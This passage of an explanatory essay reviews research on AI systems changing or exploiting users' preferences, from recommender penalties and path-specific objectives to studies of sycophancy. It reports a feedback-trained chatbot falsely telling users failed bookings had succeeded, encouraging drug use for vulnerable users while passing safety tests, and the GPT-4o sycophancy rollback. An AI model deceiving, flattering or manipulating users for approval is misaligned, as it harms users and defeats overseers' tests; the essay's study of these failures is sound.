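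Without the penalty, users came to enjoy items they would once have considered worthless. The penalty prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. The paper calls this drop slight, though a company might disagree. The increase in the other two scores is less impressive than it looks because the team trained the system to raise those scores.

In practice, a company wouldn't know its users' true preferences. When the team used only its learned model, the model overestimated the unpenalised system's total across the three scores, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. It still correctly ranked the penalised system higher. But the researchers had designed a simulation that rewards manipulation, and real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The penalty also discourages good changes that nobody has listed as safe, such as a listener's growing interest in jazz.

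### Ignoring paths of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for changing preferences without adding a penalty. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political views. The system predicts how the delicate part would develop under a default action, and scores every real action as if that part had developed that way.

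For the office assistant, this means scoring each version as if its proposals had no effect on organisers' preferences. The version that always proposes sharing then scores 65 acceptances every month, or 780 a year, compared with 900 a year for the tailored version. Extra acceptances gained by changing people's preferences no longer count, so the tailored version scores higher over any length of time.

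The system can still respond to changes that it didn't cause deliberately. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. A robot with the new objective takes the long path for 1 point, because it scores its plans as if the person were still in the way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this robot takes the short path.

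Removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated news feed where users become more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences changed more slowly than with an ordinary system, with little loss of accuracy, but they kept changing. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. The researchers consider this plausible for political views, which already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no general way to prove it.

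The scores are also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure them, because nobody can observe how people would respond to one series of suggestions if they had the preferences they would have developed under another. The engineers have to simulate their users, which requires assumptions about how preferences develop. But unlike the penalty, the method doesn't reward the system for keeping people's preferences from changing.

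### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives lead to manipulation in practice. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most settings.

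Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Common tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

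The team tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking example, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking with remarks about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this tactic.

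All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiments therefore show what training does with such users but don't measure how common they are. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon didn't prevent the manipulation. When the team tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

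In April 2025, an update trained partly on user feedback made ChatGPT's model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

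Tests before launch did not prevent this. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so they tend to favour a model that has learned to please. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the metrics are good.

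In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users eventually tire of. But if a chatbot can lastingly change what satisfies people, rewarding long-term satisfaction also gives it a stronger incentive to do so.

Later data suggest that users' approval is a poor guard against harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential, though the rate was higher for topics such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. According to The Decoder, the pattern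 reversed in some cases, so part of the approval may not last.

### How much of the flattery comes from feedback?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more. The initial direction depends on whether answers that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than the rest. Suppose the training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t·r), where r is its reward and t is small, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a share p of the original answers agree with the user, that share changes by about

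t · p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others)

With p = 0.4, a difference of 0.5 and t = 0.1, agreement rises by 1.2 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to prevent the rise.

Such a penalty could do harm if it applied equally to all agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average. But the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and it varied between subjects and datasets. People can also amplify a bias they don't share through their choices. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that when a model's biased answers are also its better ones, raters choose them for their quality and training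 reinforces the bias too.

However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. They measured whether the models gave up correct answers when users objected, echoed users' opinions, and took users' side in personal matters. The models were already about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

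This is good evidence that human preferences aren't to blame for all flattery, and it means that developers also have to check the example answers they train on. But it doesn't show that thumbs-up data is harmless, because the open models learned from prepared comparisons between answers, whereas OpenAI's additional signal came from users rating their own conversations. A chatbot can learn a lot about users from what they write but usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it has more opportunity to tailor its flattery to users. Developers can test how user feedback affects their own model by training one copy with it and one without, then comparing how the two respond to users who are wrong.
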